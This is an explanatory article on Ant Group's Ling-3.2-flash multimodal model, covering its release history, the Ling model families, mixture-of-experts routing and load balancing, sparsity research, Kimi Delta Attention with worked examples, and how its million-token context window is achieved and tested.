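# Ling-3.2-flash, Ant Group's multimodal AI model with a million-token context

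## What did Ant Group release on November 5, 2026?

Ling-3.2-flash is an AI model from Ant Group, the Chinese company that operates the payment service Alipay. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text. It is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text one small piece at a time. Companies use such models to answer questions, write software and do office tasks. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) reports that the model was released on November 5, 2026, and has 560 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active at each step, and a context window of one million tokens.

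A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, or a small patch of a picture or video frame. The model converts patches into the same kind of list of numbers it uses for words. The context window is the most tokens the model can consider at once. English runs to roughly four tokens for every three words, so a million tokens would hold about 750,000 words, or about eight novels of ordinary length. Images and video count toward the same limit.

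Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what a model has learned. A model with more parameters can generally hold more knowledge, but it needs more memory. Ling-3.2-flash activates only about 4.5% of its parameters for a given token, because the Ling models send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The number of activated parameters largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

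Chinese coverage dates the launch a day later, to November 6. In *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布*, published that morning on the technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reported that Ant's model team had announced the model that day. An announcement late on the 5th would fit both accounts. The entries in Ant Ling's *Changelog*, the company's own record of releases, are undated.

Ant calls the model "native multimodal", a developer's term for a model that learned from text and images or video together and needs no separate model to describe pictures to it. In Ant Group's *Ling*, a guide to the series, the company stresses four abilities:

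- **Complex visual understanding:** reasoning about what an image or video contains, beyond captioning it.
- **Long multimodal agent tasks:** an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Ant's claim is that this one keeps to its goal over many steps while making decisions from what it sees as well as what it reads.
- **3D understanding and interaction:** working with three-dimensional scenes and the spatial relations between the things in them.
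- **Medical images and documents:** interpreting scans and written reports, as an aid to professionals.

These are statements of purpose. How well the model does any of it is a separate matter, and the guide gives no measurements.

At launch, Ant offered the model through a chat page and an API, an interface through which other software sends requests to the model. The API accepts the request formats of OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers who already use those companies' models have little code to change, and Ant made access free for the first two weeks. In both cases the model runs on Ant's servers. The launch notice lists no download, although Ant released several earlier Ling models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them under a stated licence. Ant usually calls this "open source", though that term strictly promises more, such as the training code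 and information about the data.

### The company and its model families

Ant Group began as the payments arm of Alibaba, the e-commerce company that set up Alipay in 2004 and still owns about a third of Ant. Ant is based in Hangzhou and also works in banking and consumer credit. It publishes its AI research under the name inclusionAI, which describes itself as the home of Ant's "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) initiative". AGI usually means AI that could match people across most intellectual work. inclusionAI publishes its models' weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The commercial service is called Ant Ling in English and 百灵 (Bailing, "lark") in Chinese, so Chinese reports on "Ant Bailing" are about the same models.

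Ant sorts its models into three families. Ling is the general-purpose line. Ring is the reasoning line, whose models work through a problem at length before answering. Ming is the multimodal line, which Ant Ling says can both understand and generate text, images, audio and video.

The division of work among Ling, Ring and Ming has changed. Ling-3.0-flash, from July 2026, lets users switch extended reasoning on or off, and extended reasoning had been Ring's purpose. Ant's home page now shows only Ling and Ming, and the newest Ring model in the changelog, Ring-2.6-1T, predates the 3.0 series. Ming's recent releases are for speech and image generation, while Ling models now interpret images and video. Ling-3.2-flash therefore does work that Ant offered under another name a year earlier.

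### From Ling 1.0 to Ling 3.2

The first Ling series dates from March 2025, and Ant built it partly to show what the company could do without the best hardware. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) describes a Ling model of 300 billion parameters scaled up without premium versions of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) According to Ant's guide, the hardware did not include Nvidia's A100 or H100, which were standard in American laboratories and which US export rules restricted in China.

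Ling 2.0 followed in October 2025 and expanded the line to a trillion parameters. Ant trained it in FP8, a format that saves memory and time by storing each number in eight bits. The 2.5 series, released in February 2026, produced output faster, handled longer inputs and began using tools. The 2.6 series, released in April, focused on completing whole tasks with less computing per task. It included a trillion-parameter flagship, Ling-2.6-1T, and a much smaller model, Ling-2.6-flash. Ant Group announced the smaller model as having 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active, and promoted its efficiency.

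The 3.0 series changed the internal design, mainly in how the model keeps track of earlier tokens. 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026) dates the release of Ling-3.0-flash to July 24 and of its weights to August 7. The weights of Ling-3.0-tiny, which has 7.9 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, came out on August 11. On August 20 Ant also published "base" versions of both models, taken from before the last stage of training turned them into assistants. It released six snapshots in all, from different points in the training, so that other developers could continue training from any of them with their own data.

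The Ling models worked only with text until September 9, when Ant released Ling-3.0-flash-VL ("VL" for vision and language), the first native multimodal model in the series, together with its weights (杨, 2026, *蚂蚁百灵系列首个原生多模态模型 Ling-3.0-flash-VL 发布开源*). Three weeks later, Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash, a far larger text model, as TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026) reported on September 30. Ant had designed it for a million tokens but capped the two-week free trial at 256,000, and promised the full window and the weights afterwards. *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash* (杨, 2026) reported that Ant released the weights on October 15. Ant's own history of the series lists 3.1 under October.

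Ant released Ling-3.2-flash five weeks after Ling-3.1-flash. The two models have the same published size, but Ling-3.2-flash also accepts images and video. On November 24, Ant released a smaller multimodal model, Ling-3.2-air. TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) reported that Ling-3.2-air's weights were available from the first day, under a licence that allows commercial use and modification.

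| Model | Launch (2026) | Input | Total parameters | Activated per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-2.6-flash | April | text | 104 billion | 7.4 billion |
| Ling-3.0-flash | July 24 | text | 124 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | September 9 | text, images, video | 124 billion | 5.5 billion |
| Ling-3.1-flash | September 30 | text | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| Ling-3.2-flash | November 5 | text, images, video | 560 billion | 25 billion |
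| Ling-3.2-air | November 24 | text, images, video | 124 billion | 5.5 billion |

### What "flash" means, and which model Ant recommends

"Flash" usually marks the fast, cheap model in an AI product family, and Ant used it that way in April 2026. By the end of September, Ant was using the name for a model more than five times as large and calling the old flash size "air". Ling-3.2-air has the same parameter counts as Ling-3.0-flash-VL, and IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) describes it as a continuation of that model's architecture. The label seems to have changed with the 3.1 generation, since inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, the page for a medical model with "air" in its name, lists Ling-3.0-flash-VL as the model's basis.

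Ant Group has also dropped "VL" from the names of at least its general models, so the names don't show that Ling-3.1-flash is a text model and Ling-3.2-flash accepts images. The version number therefore matters when looking up test results, because Ling-3.0-flash has less than a quarter of Ling-3.2-flash's parameters and Ling-3.1-flash can't process images.

Nor does the higher version number mean that Ling-3.2-flash has replaced its predecessor. Ant's home page announces the new model as live and still gives the label "Flagship" to Ling-3.1-flash, with "Native Multimodal" beside Ling-3.2-flash. The advice in Ant Group's guide follows the same division:

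- Ling-3.2-flash is for complex multimodal work in the four areas that Ant stresses.
- Ling-3.1-flash is for office work, long software projects and complex agent tasks, where Ant also credits it with strong knowledge of the world.
- Ling-3.0-flash-VL is for more routine visual jobs, such as turning a picture of a web page into code or operating a program through its screen.
- Ling-3.0-flash is for cheap processing of text in bulk, or for cases where the reply has to come at once.
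- Ling-3.0-tiny is for devices without a connection or with little computing power.

Ling-3.2-air is missing from the list. Ant says it improves on Ling-3.0-flash-VL at the same size, so the third recommendation is probably out of date.

The division suggests that Ling-3.2-flash is Ling-3.1-flash with vision added, but Ant has not confirmed this. Ant usually names a parent model. inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-VL* traces that model to Ling-3.0-flash, and inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash* traces a 560-billion-parameter medical model to Ling-3.1-flash. Neither the guide nor the launch notice names a parent for Ling-3.2-flash, and Ant Ling's *Blog*, which has long posts on several earlier models, has no post on this one.

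The circumstantial evidence that Ant built the multimodal model from the text model is fairly good. Their published sizes match, and Ant released models in the same order in the summer, with a multimodal version just under seven weeks after the text model. Five weeks would be very little time to train a model of this size from scratch, though Ant could have trained the two side by side. The matching sizes would fit that too, because two separate models can share a design. The sizes could also differ slightly, since adding vision to Ling-3.0-flash raised its activated parameters from 5.1 to 5.5 billion, and rounding to 25 billion could hide a difference of 0.4 billion.

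So the internals of Ling-3.2-flash have to be inferred largely from related models. Ling-3.1-flash is the closest in size, Ling-3.0-flash-VL is the one whose image handling Ant has described in some detail, and Ling-3.2-air has the same version number but is less than a quarter of the size of Ling-3.2-flash.

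## How can a model with 560 billion parameters use only 25 billion at a time?

Ling-3.2-flash leaves most of its parameters idle because it is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model with small subnetworks called experts. Ant Group describes the whole Ling series this way. Its guide gives two parameter counts for Ling-3.2-flash but not the number or size of its experts. Ant has published a table of dimensions for Ling-3.0-flash, the best-documented close relative.

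### One token's path through a layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,560 in Ling-3.0-flash), and each layer adjusts that vector. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately. An MoE model splits the feed-forward part into experts.

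Ling-3.0-flash has 42 layers. Two have an ordinary "dense" feed-forward part, a single network that processes every token in full. Each of the other 40 layers contains 512 "routed" experts, which work only when chosen, and one shared expert, which works on every token. In such a layer:

1. A small component called the router compares the token's vector with learned values for each of the 512 routed experts and gives each expert a score.
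2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores. The other 504 do nothing for this token.
3. The eight chosen experts and the shared expert all process the same vector.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight based on its score, then adds everything together.

As a formula:

y = shared(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the input vector and y is the result. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is its weight, and the sum includes only the eight chosen experts. The next layer has its own router and its own 512 experts, so a token passes through 320 of the model's 20,480 routed experts in total.

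The division of work among the experts comes from training, which adjusts the experts and the router together. Ant's engineers don't assign subjects such as law or chemistry, and the resulting division need not match any category a person would recognize.

### Counting the parameters

We can estimate where Ling-3.0-flash's parameters are from its published dimensions. The experts in the Ling 2.0 models used SwiGLU, an arrangement with three tables of parameters per expert, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report by Ant's Ling Team. If Ling-3.0-flash uses the same arrangement, each expert has 3 × 2,560 × 768 parameters, or about 5.9 million. The routed experts together would have about 121 billion, which is 97% of the model's 124 billion.

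For each token, the eight chosen experts and the shared expert use about 2.1 billion parameters across the 40 layers. Ant reports 5.1 billion activated parameters in total. The other 3 billion are in the attention parts, the two dense layers, and the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, all of which every token uses, so the model activates 4.1% of its parameters even though fewer than 2% of its experts run.

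Each activated parameter requires roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Ling-3.2-flash therefore needs about 50 billion operations per token, compared with 1.12 trillion for a dense model with 560 billion parameters. This estimate excludes the attention operations that compare a token with earlier ones, which can grow with the length of the input.

Many combinations of expert count, expert size and attention design would give the model's activated share of 4.5%, so that figure doesn't reveal how many experts it has. It isn't safe to assume 512 experts with eight chosen, because inclusionAI says that Ling-3.1-flash, the text model of the same size, improved on the architecture of Ling-3.0-flash, and the expert layers may have changed. Adding vision probably didn't change them. Ling-3.0-flash-VL kept the 512 experts of its text parent, according to *Ling 3.0 flash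 VL*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, a program for running models. If Ant built Ling-3.2-flash from Ling-3.1-flash, those two models probably share their expert layout too.

### What the design does not save

An MoE model needs memory for all its parameters, because it may use any expert for the next token. At one byte per parameter, 560 billion parameters take about 560 gigabytes, no matter how few the model uses at a time.

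Published figures for Ling-3.1-flash indicate how much of that memory the experts take. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026) reports that Ant shrank the stored weights from about 534 to 292 gigabytes. Ant did this by storing the routed experts in a four-bit format and keeping the dense layers at eight bits, according to 凤凰网科技's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026). Going from eight bits to four saves at most half the space, so to save 242 gigabytes, the routed experts must have taken up at least 484 of the original 534, or about nine-tenths.

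Speed also doesn't increase in proportion to the arithmetic saved. A server normally processes tokens from many users in a batch, and different tokens use different experts. Each token in Ling-3.0-flash uses eight of the 512 experts in a layer. If the router chose them at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 63% of the experts, and a batch of 256 would use 98%. In practice, similar tokens tend to share experts, but a busy server still has to read most of the model from memory at each step.

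Reading parameters from memory often takes longer than calculating with them, so servers process tokens in batches to use each parameter many times per read. In a dense model, a batch of 256 tokens uses every parameter 256 times. In an expert layer of Ling-3.0-flash, each routed expert receives an average of four tokens from the same batch. If the experts are spread across several chips, the token vectors also have to travel between chips and back in every layer.

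### Keeping all the experts busy

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Early in training, some experts receive more tokens by chance. They learn faster, so their outputs become more useful, and training then makes the router choose them more often. In the worst case, most experts hardly learn and only take up memory. Milder imbalance wastes time, because chips with less work have to wait for the chip that holds the busiest experts.

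A common remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training tries to minimize. The drawback is that the penalty can pull against the main goal of predicting text well. For Ling 2.0, Ant instead adapted a method from DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company. Each expert has an adjustable number, its bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. In DeepSeek's design, the bias affects only which experts run and leaves the weights of their outputs alone. During training, the bias rises for underused experts and falls for overused ones. *Every Activation Boosted* gives Ant's version of the update:

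bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × (sign(eᵢ) − mean(sign(e)))

The bias of expert i is bᵢ, and u is a small step size. The error eᵢ measures how far the expert is from an even share of the tokens, and is positive if it received too few. Suppose one of four experts is overloaded and three are underused. The signs of their errors are −1, +1, +1 and +1, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each sign and multiplying by u lowers the overloaded expert's bias by 1.5u and raises each of the others by 0.5u. These changes add up to zero, which keeps the biases centred on zero and stops them all drifting in one direction.

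Some MoE systems also limit how many tokens an expert can accept and skip the excess. Ling 2.0 doesn't skip any tokens, which protects quality but makes speed depend more on spreading them evenly across the experts. Ant's guide doesn't explain how Ling-3.2-flash balances the load among its experts.

### How far can sparsity go?

Ant chose its expert layouts after a large set of experiments. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to find which MoE designs use computing power most efficiently. They measured "efficiency leverage", the computing a dense model needs to reach a given loss (error in predicting text) divided by the computing an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means that the MoE model needs half as much computing.

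The team started from a design that activates two of 64 routed experts plus a shared one, then varied one feature at a time, using up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations of training compute. They first worked out suitable training settings for each amount of compute. This matters for a fair comparison because each expert processes only some of the tokens in a batch, so MoE models do better with larger batches than dense models do.

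The most important feature was the activation ratio, the share of experts that run for each token. The researchers kept the arithmetic per token constant and increased the number of experts from two to 256, which lowered the ratio from 100% to 0.8%. Loss kept falling as the ratio dropped, and the sparsest design was the best at every budget.

When the team divided the same total capacity into more, smaller experts, going from 64 to 512, loss first fell and then rose. They measured expert size by "granularity", which is twice the length of the token vector divided by the width of an expert, and found that values between about 8 and 12 worked best. Poor load balance made the models worse overall and shifted the optimum toward fewer, larger experts. One shared expert worked best for large training runs. Making the first few layers dense had little effect on quality, but it reduced the total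 parameter count and made load balancing easier.

Tian and colleagues combined these results into a formula for leverage. For a training budget of 10²² operations and a granularity of 12, it comes to roughly:

leverage ≈ (A + 0.016)^−0.64

where A is the activation ratio. At a ratio of 3.1% this gives about 7. The added 0.016 means that returns diminish as A approaches zero. The exponent gets stronger as the training budget grows, so the formula predicts a larger advantage for larger training runs.

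To check the prediction, the team trained a pilot MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion parameters and 0.85 billion activated, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much computing. But their final losses were nearly equal, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 across 34 benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model.

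That is good evidence for the sevenfold figure at this size, but the results varied widely between tests. The MoE model led on 25 of the 34 tests, but on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored only 35.7 against 48.0. Almost a third of its overall lead came from one coding test, HumanEval-Plus. That result is odd because the model scored 51.8 on HumanEval-Plus but only 35.4 on HumanEval, which has the same problems with less strict checks. The MoE model also had almost three times as many parameters to store.

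Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they counted only theoretical operations, not the costs of hardware and infrastructure. They also assumed that the design features act largely independently, so their formula could miss interactions between them. Clark and colleagues (2022) had concluded that the advantage of MoE models fades as they grow. The Ant team attributes this to Clark's group training every model on the same amount of data, which leaves MoE models under-trained. The pilot fits that explanation, since its loss fell more slowly at first and caught up later. But Ling-3.2-flash is 20 times the size of the largest model in the Ant study, so the leverage at that scale is an extrapolation.

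### What changed after Ling 2.0

Ant applied the findings to all three Ling 2.0 models. Each of their MoE layers has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which are chosen for each token. *Every Activation Boosted* claims the same sevenfold efficiency for these models, and says that Ling-flash-2.0, with 6.1 billion activated parameters, matches or beats dense models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. These benchmark comparisons are weaker evidence than the pilot because they also reflect differences in the finished models' data and training.

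The 3.0 series lowered the activation ratio further in its main model, but Ant didn't use the same ratio for every size. The laptop-sized Ling-3.0-tiny has only 128 routed experts per MoE layer, according to *Ling 3.0 tiny*, vLLM's guide to running the model. A small model has less reason to be very sparse, since a large pool of experts would not fit on a small device.

| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Chosen + shared | Total parameters | Activated parameters | Activated share |
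|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 256 | 8 + 1 | 103 billion | 6.1 billion | 5.9% |
| Ling-1T | 256 | 8 + 1 | 1 trillion | 51 billion | 5.1% |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 128 | 8 + 1 | 7.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 16% |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 512 | 8 + 1 | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.1% |

Between Ling-flash-2.0 and Ling-3.0-flash, the total parameter count rose by a fifth while the activated count fell by a sixth. The share of experts activated halved, from 3.5% to 1.75%. By the formula above, that change alone would raise leverage by roughly 30%, from about 6.7 to 8.7. All else equal, it would also double the memory needed for the experts. The experts in Ling-3.0-flash are somewhat larger than the study recommended, with a granularity of 6.7, so Ant doesn't seem to have followed the recommendation strictly.

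## How can it take in a million tokens?

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *You don't need long context* that *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens in English, so Ling-3.2-flash could accept the whole novel in one request. The model's window holds about 1,500 pages of 500 words each.

Video uses up the window faster. The number of tokens in a frame depends on its resolution and on how the model divides it. If each frame took 250 tokens and the model received one frame per second, a million tokens would hold about 67 minutes of video.

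Ordinary attention takes a great deal of computation on inputs this long. The Ling 3.0 models avoid most of that computation because most of their layers use a memory that stays the same size however long the input is. Ling-3.2-flash probably works the same way, but Ant's guide doesn't say how its layers are arranged, so the account below describes Ling-3.0-flash.

### Why ordinary attention gets expensive

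An attention layer turns each token's vector into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value is the content filed under it. The query is what the layer matches against the labels. For each new token, the layer:

1. compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token;
2. converts the scores into weights that add up to one, with higher scores getting much larger weights;
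3. adds up the values in proportion to those weights.

As a formula:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

Here oₜ is the output for token t, d is the length of a key, and both sums run over all the tokens up to t.

An input of N tokens therefore needs about N²/2 comparisons. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so 100 times as much text needs 10,000 times as many comparisons. Each layer makes these comparisons separately in several parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. Ling-3.0-flash has 32 heads per layer.

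Memory grows only in proportion to length, but it can still be the tighter limit. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. SGLang's *Kimi K3* calculates the size of this cache for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With ordinary attention, each of K3's 93 layers would store 48 kilobytes per token, or about 49 gigabytes for a million tokens.

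### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention replaces the growing record with one table of numbers, S. In its simplest form, the layer multiplies each token's key by its value and adds the result to the table. Reading the table with a query returns a blend of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

The table stays the same size, but this simple version never removes anything. If a text gives a meeting time as 3 o'clock and later changes it to 5, both values are stored under the same key, and a query for the time returns their sum, 8.

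One remedy is to let old content fade. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which covers Ant's Ring-Linear-2.0 models, describes linear attention with a fixed rate of decay. For the 3.0 series, Ant switched to Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a layer type from Moonshot that can also correct individual entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced it with this update:

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

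oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before token t arrives, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer calculates two extra quantities from each token. One is α, a list of retention rates between 0 and 1, with one rate for each dimension (or "channel") of the key. The other is β, a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write. The layer also scales each key to a length of 1. One update then works like this:

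1. **Forget.** The layer multiplies each row of the memory by its own retention rate. This is the Diag(αₜ) term.
2. **Look up.** It reads what the faded memory now returns for the new key.
3. **Overwrite.** It subtracts that old answer from the new value and writes the difference under the key, multiplied by β. With β = 1 the new value fully replaces the old one, and with β = 0 nothing changes.
4. **Read out.** It reads the updated memory with the token's query to produce the output.

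A memory with two channels can show all of this. In the table below, each value is a single number, so the memory is a pair of numbers, and β is always 1.

| Fact in the text | Key | Value | Retention rates | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is at 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| It is in room 10 | (0, 1) | 10 | (1, 1) | (3, 10) |
| The meeting moves to 5 | (1, 0) | 5 | (1, 0.5) | (5, 5) |
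| Twelve people will come | (0.6, 0.8) | 12 | (1, 1) | (8, 9) |

In the third row, the layer first applies forgetting, which halves the second channel and changes the memory from (3, 10) to (3, 5). The lookup for the key (1, 0) returns 3, the old time. The new time is 5, so the layer adds the difference, 2, under that key, and the memory becomes (5, 5). A query for the time then correctly returns 5.

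Overwriting changed only the entry for the meeting time, but forgetting reduced everything in the second channel, so the room number is now wrong. Training adjusts how the layer sets its retention rates so that, ideally, it clears content that later text won't need. However, the layer has to set those rates before seeing that text.

In the last row, the memory is full. Two channels allow only two fully independent keys, so the third key has to overlap with the others. The lookup returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the layer writes the missing 5 along the key, which adds 3 to the first channel and 4 to the second. The number of people is now stored correctly, but a query for the meeting time returns 8 instead of 5.

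Real memories are much larger. Zhang and colleagues used 128 channels per head, which allows 128 independent keys in each head, and a model has many heads and layers. But a million tokens can contain far more facts than that, and keys in real text are rarely fully independent.

Slow fading also matters at this scale. A channel with a constant retention rate of 0.999 loses half its content in about 700 tokens. To keep half for a million tokens, the average rate would have to be about 0.9999993.

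Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanism on small two-layer models, using artificial tasks of 256 to 2,048 tokens. The models had to repeat a sequence backwards, recall the values paired with several keys, or keep track of 64 separate stacks of items. KDA had the highest accuracy on all three tasks as the sequences grew. Mamba2, an older design that fades its memory but doesn't correct entries, failed all three. This is good evidence that overwriting helps, though even the longest test was about 500 times shorter than Ling-3.2-flash's window.

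### Why some layers keep full attention

Of Ling-3.0-flash's 42 layers, 35 use KDA and seven use Gated MLA, a form of full attention. The layers repeat in groups of five KDA layers and one MLA layer. According to AntLing's *Ling-3.0-flash* (2026), Ant trained the model with this mix from the start. Ant made Ling-2.6-flash by converting an existing design through further training, with seven linear-attention layers for each MLA layer. The 3.0 series therefore has a somewhat larger share of full attention.

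The full-attention layers are there for exact recall. They keep a separate record of every token, so the model can still find a phone number or variable name from 500,000 tokens earlier, even if the KDA layers have lost it. Retrieval can still fail, because a good match has to stand out among a million scores.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) makes each record smaller. The layer compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector that all the heads use, instead of storing them in full for every head. "Gated" means the layer multiplies its output by learned values that depend on the current token, so it can pass on less when the earlier text contains little of use.

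Zhang and colleagues compared several mixtures at equal training compute. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Moonshot chose three to one. Ant's ratio of five to one lies between two of the tested settings, and the differences there are small. But these models were trained on inputs of only 4,096 tokens, and perplexity isn't very sensitive to this choice. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) concludes that the ratio of linear to full layers mainly affects recall. Ant's ratio could therefore hurt performance on long retrieval tasks more than the table suggests.

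### How much memory the mixture saves

DeepSeek's published MLA design stores 576 numbers per token in each MLA layer, or 1,152 bytes at two bytes per number. We use that figure below to illustrate the estimated saving for Ling-3.0-flash, though Ant may use a different size.

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 MLA layers of 42, as in Ling-3.0-flash | 0.06 GB | 2.1 GB | 8.1 GB |
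| All 42 layers MLA | 0.39 GB | 12.4 GB | 48.4 GB |

The 35 KDA layers also need memory, but the amount doesn't grow with the input. If each head has a table of 128 by 128 numbers at four bytes each, the total is about 73 megabytes. MLA in the same 35 layers would need more than that for any input over about 1,800 tokens.

These amounts are for a single request, so ten users with million-token inputs would need about 81 gigabytes with the mixture and 484 with MLA throughout. The mixture also cuts the number of comparisons between tokens to a sixth, but that number still grows with the square of the input length in the seven MLA layers.

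Moonshot's published results are consistent with this. Its test model, Kimi Linear, has 48 billion parameters and uses full attention in one layer in four. Zhang and colleagues report that it needs up to 75% less cache than a version that uses MLA in every layer, and generates up to six times as many tokens per second at a context length of a million tokens.

For Ling-3.2-flash, each MLA layer would add about 1.15 gigabytes at a million tokens if it stored the same 576 numbers. The number of MLA layers is unknown. As with the experts, the main uncertainty is what changed between 3.0 and 3.1, since Ant Group says Ling-3.0-flash-VL kept the five-to-one pattern of its text model. Attention can change even between versions with similar numbers. When Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it kept all 69 KDA layers but replaced the 24 MLA layers with sparse attention, according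 to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Sparse attention uses only a selected part of the earlier text for each token. This reduces arithmetic, but the model still has to store the whole record.

### How developers lengthen the window

Besides having enough memory for a million tokens, a model has to learn to make good use of them. Developers usually start training on short inputs, because long ones take more computation and most documents are short, and then move on to longer ones. Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash first on inputs of 8,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 256,000.

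The main technical difficulty is encoding each token's position. Full attention by itself has no information about the order of tokens, so most models add it by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. The angle grows with the token's position, which makes the match between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and the slowest may complete only a fraction of a turn over the training length. A longer input then produces angles that never occurred in training.

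A method called YaRN rescales the positions to avoid this. To make the window four times as long, it slows the slow pairs by a factor of four, so that at token 1,000,000 they have the angles they previously had at token 250,000. It leaves the fast pairs alone because they have already gone through every angle many times and they carry the order of neighbouring words. It partly slows the pairs in between. YaRN also sharpens the attention weights slightly to compensate for the larger number of tokens.

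A native window is the context length covered in training. An extended window goes further by rescaling positions, sometimes with a little extra training, and quality is less certain near its far end. AntLing describes Ling-3.0-flash as having a native window of 256,000 tokens that users can extend to a million. The terms are somewhat loose, since Ant's recommended settings already use YaRN, a rescaling method, at 256,000. In its guide for Ling-3.2-flash, Ant lists a window of "up to 1M" but doesn't say how much of it is native.

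Moonshot avoided rescaling. Its MLA layers have no position signal, and the KDA layers supply the order because older entries have been faded and overwritten more times than recent ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with rotated positions in the MLA layers. It averaged 51.8 across eight long-context scores at 128,000 tokens, against 54.5 for the version without them. YaRN only works on rotated positions, so Ling-3.0-flash appears to use the option that did worse in Moonshot's test. Ant may have had good reasons for this, and a 2.7-point difference in one experiment may not carry over to a much larger model.

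Less is known about how the linear layers handle inputs this long. They have no angles to rescale, but training tuned their retention rates to the lengths it covered. *SpectralShift* (2026) points out that technical reports on hybrid models with million-token windows explain little about how developers extended the linear layers.

Small experiments suggest that this can go badly wrong. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) reports results for hybrids with four KDA layers per full-attention layer. A 6.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.4 at 8,000 tokens and 15.7 at 32,000. With twice as much training data, perplexity improved to 11.0 at 8,000 tokens but jumped to 621 at 32,000, meaning the model's predictions had broken down. Limiting how long the memory could retain content largely prevented the problem in the smaller training run, keeping perplexity at about 12.4 at both lengths.

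Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, which should protect it from a failure at such short lengths. It could still fail in the same way between 256,000 and a million tokens, unless Ant trained or adjusted it for that range.

### Does accuracy hold up over the whole window?

In its guide, Ant claims that the Ling models retrieve information over long distances "without noticeable degradation", whether it appears at the beginning, middle or end of the input. The claim covers the whole series, and the guide includes no test or score to support it. AntLing's benchmarks for Ling-3.0-flash include long-context tasks, but that model's native window is only a quarter as long as the one Ant advertises for Ling-3.2-flash.

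The best evidence for the claim comes from Moonshot's model. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, varying only the attention, and tested them at a context length of 128,000 tokens. One of the models used Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of KDA that has one retention rate per head instead of one per channel.

| Test | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet + MLA | KDA + MLA |
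|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (finding and tracking planted facts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (telling similar passages apart) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code in a large project) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining facts from several articles) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

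The KDA mixture did best on average, so replacing most of the full attention with KDA needn't weaken recall. It was slightly behind on the two tests of answering questions from realistic documents. Moonshot then trained the same design on 5.7 trillion tokens, and that model scored 95.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and 94.8 at a million. A loss of 0.6 points over an eightfold increase in length would fit Ant's wording.

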